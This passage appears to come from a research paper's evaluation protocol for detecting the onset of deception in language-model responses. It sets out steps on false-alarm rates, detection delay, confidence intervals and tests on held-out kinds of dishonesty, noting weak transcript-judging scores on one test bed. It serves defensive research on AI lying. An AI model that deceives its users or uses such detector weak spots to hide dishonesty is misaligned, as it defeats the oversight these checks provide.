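3. **Report false alarms per response** on another 1,000 honest responses, with separate figures for ordinary chat and for honest text about deception.
4. **Report detection delay and missed onsets together.** Give the share of onsets caught within 5, 20 and 50 tokens and the share never caught, not just an average delay over the caught ones. List alarms before the onset separately, since some may reflect a plan to lie and others are accidents. With 100 labelled onsets, each share has a margin of error of up to 10 points.
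5. **Run the four comparisons** at the same false-alarm rate per response, and add the last-token score and the model's own verdict on its transcript.
6. **Calculate every confidence interval** by resampling responses, or scenarios where responses share one.
7. **Test unseen kinds of dishonesty.** Leave one kind out of training and calibration, such as denials of knowledge, then test on it with the threshold unchanged. Repeat this for each kind and report the results separately. An average can hide a failure: when Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged transcripts in Wang and colleagues' test beds, its AUROC was 0.95 on MASK and 0.64 on Password Lock.
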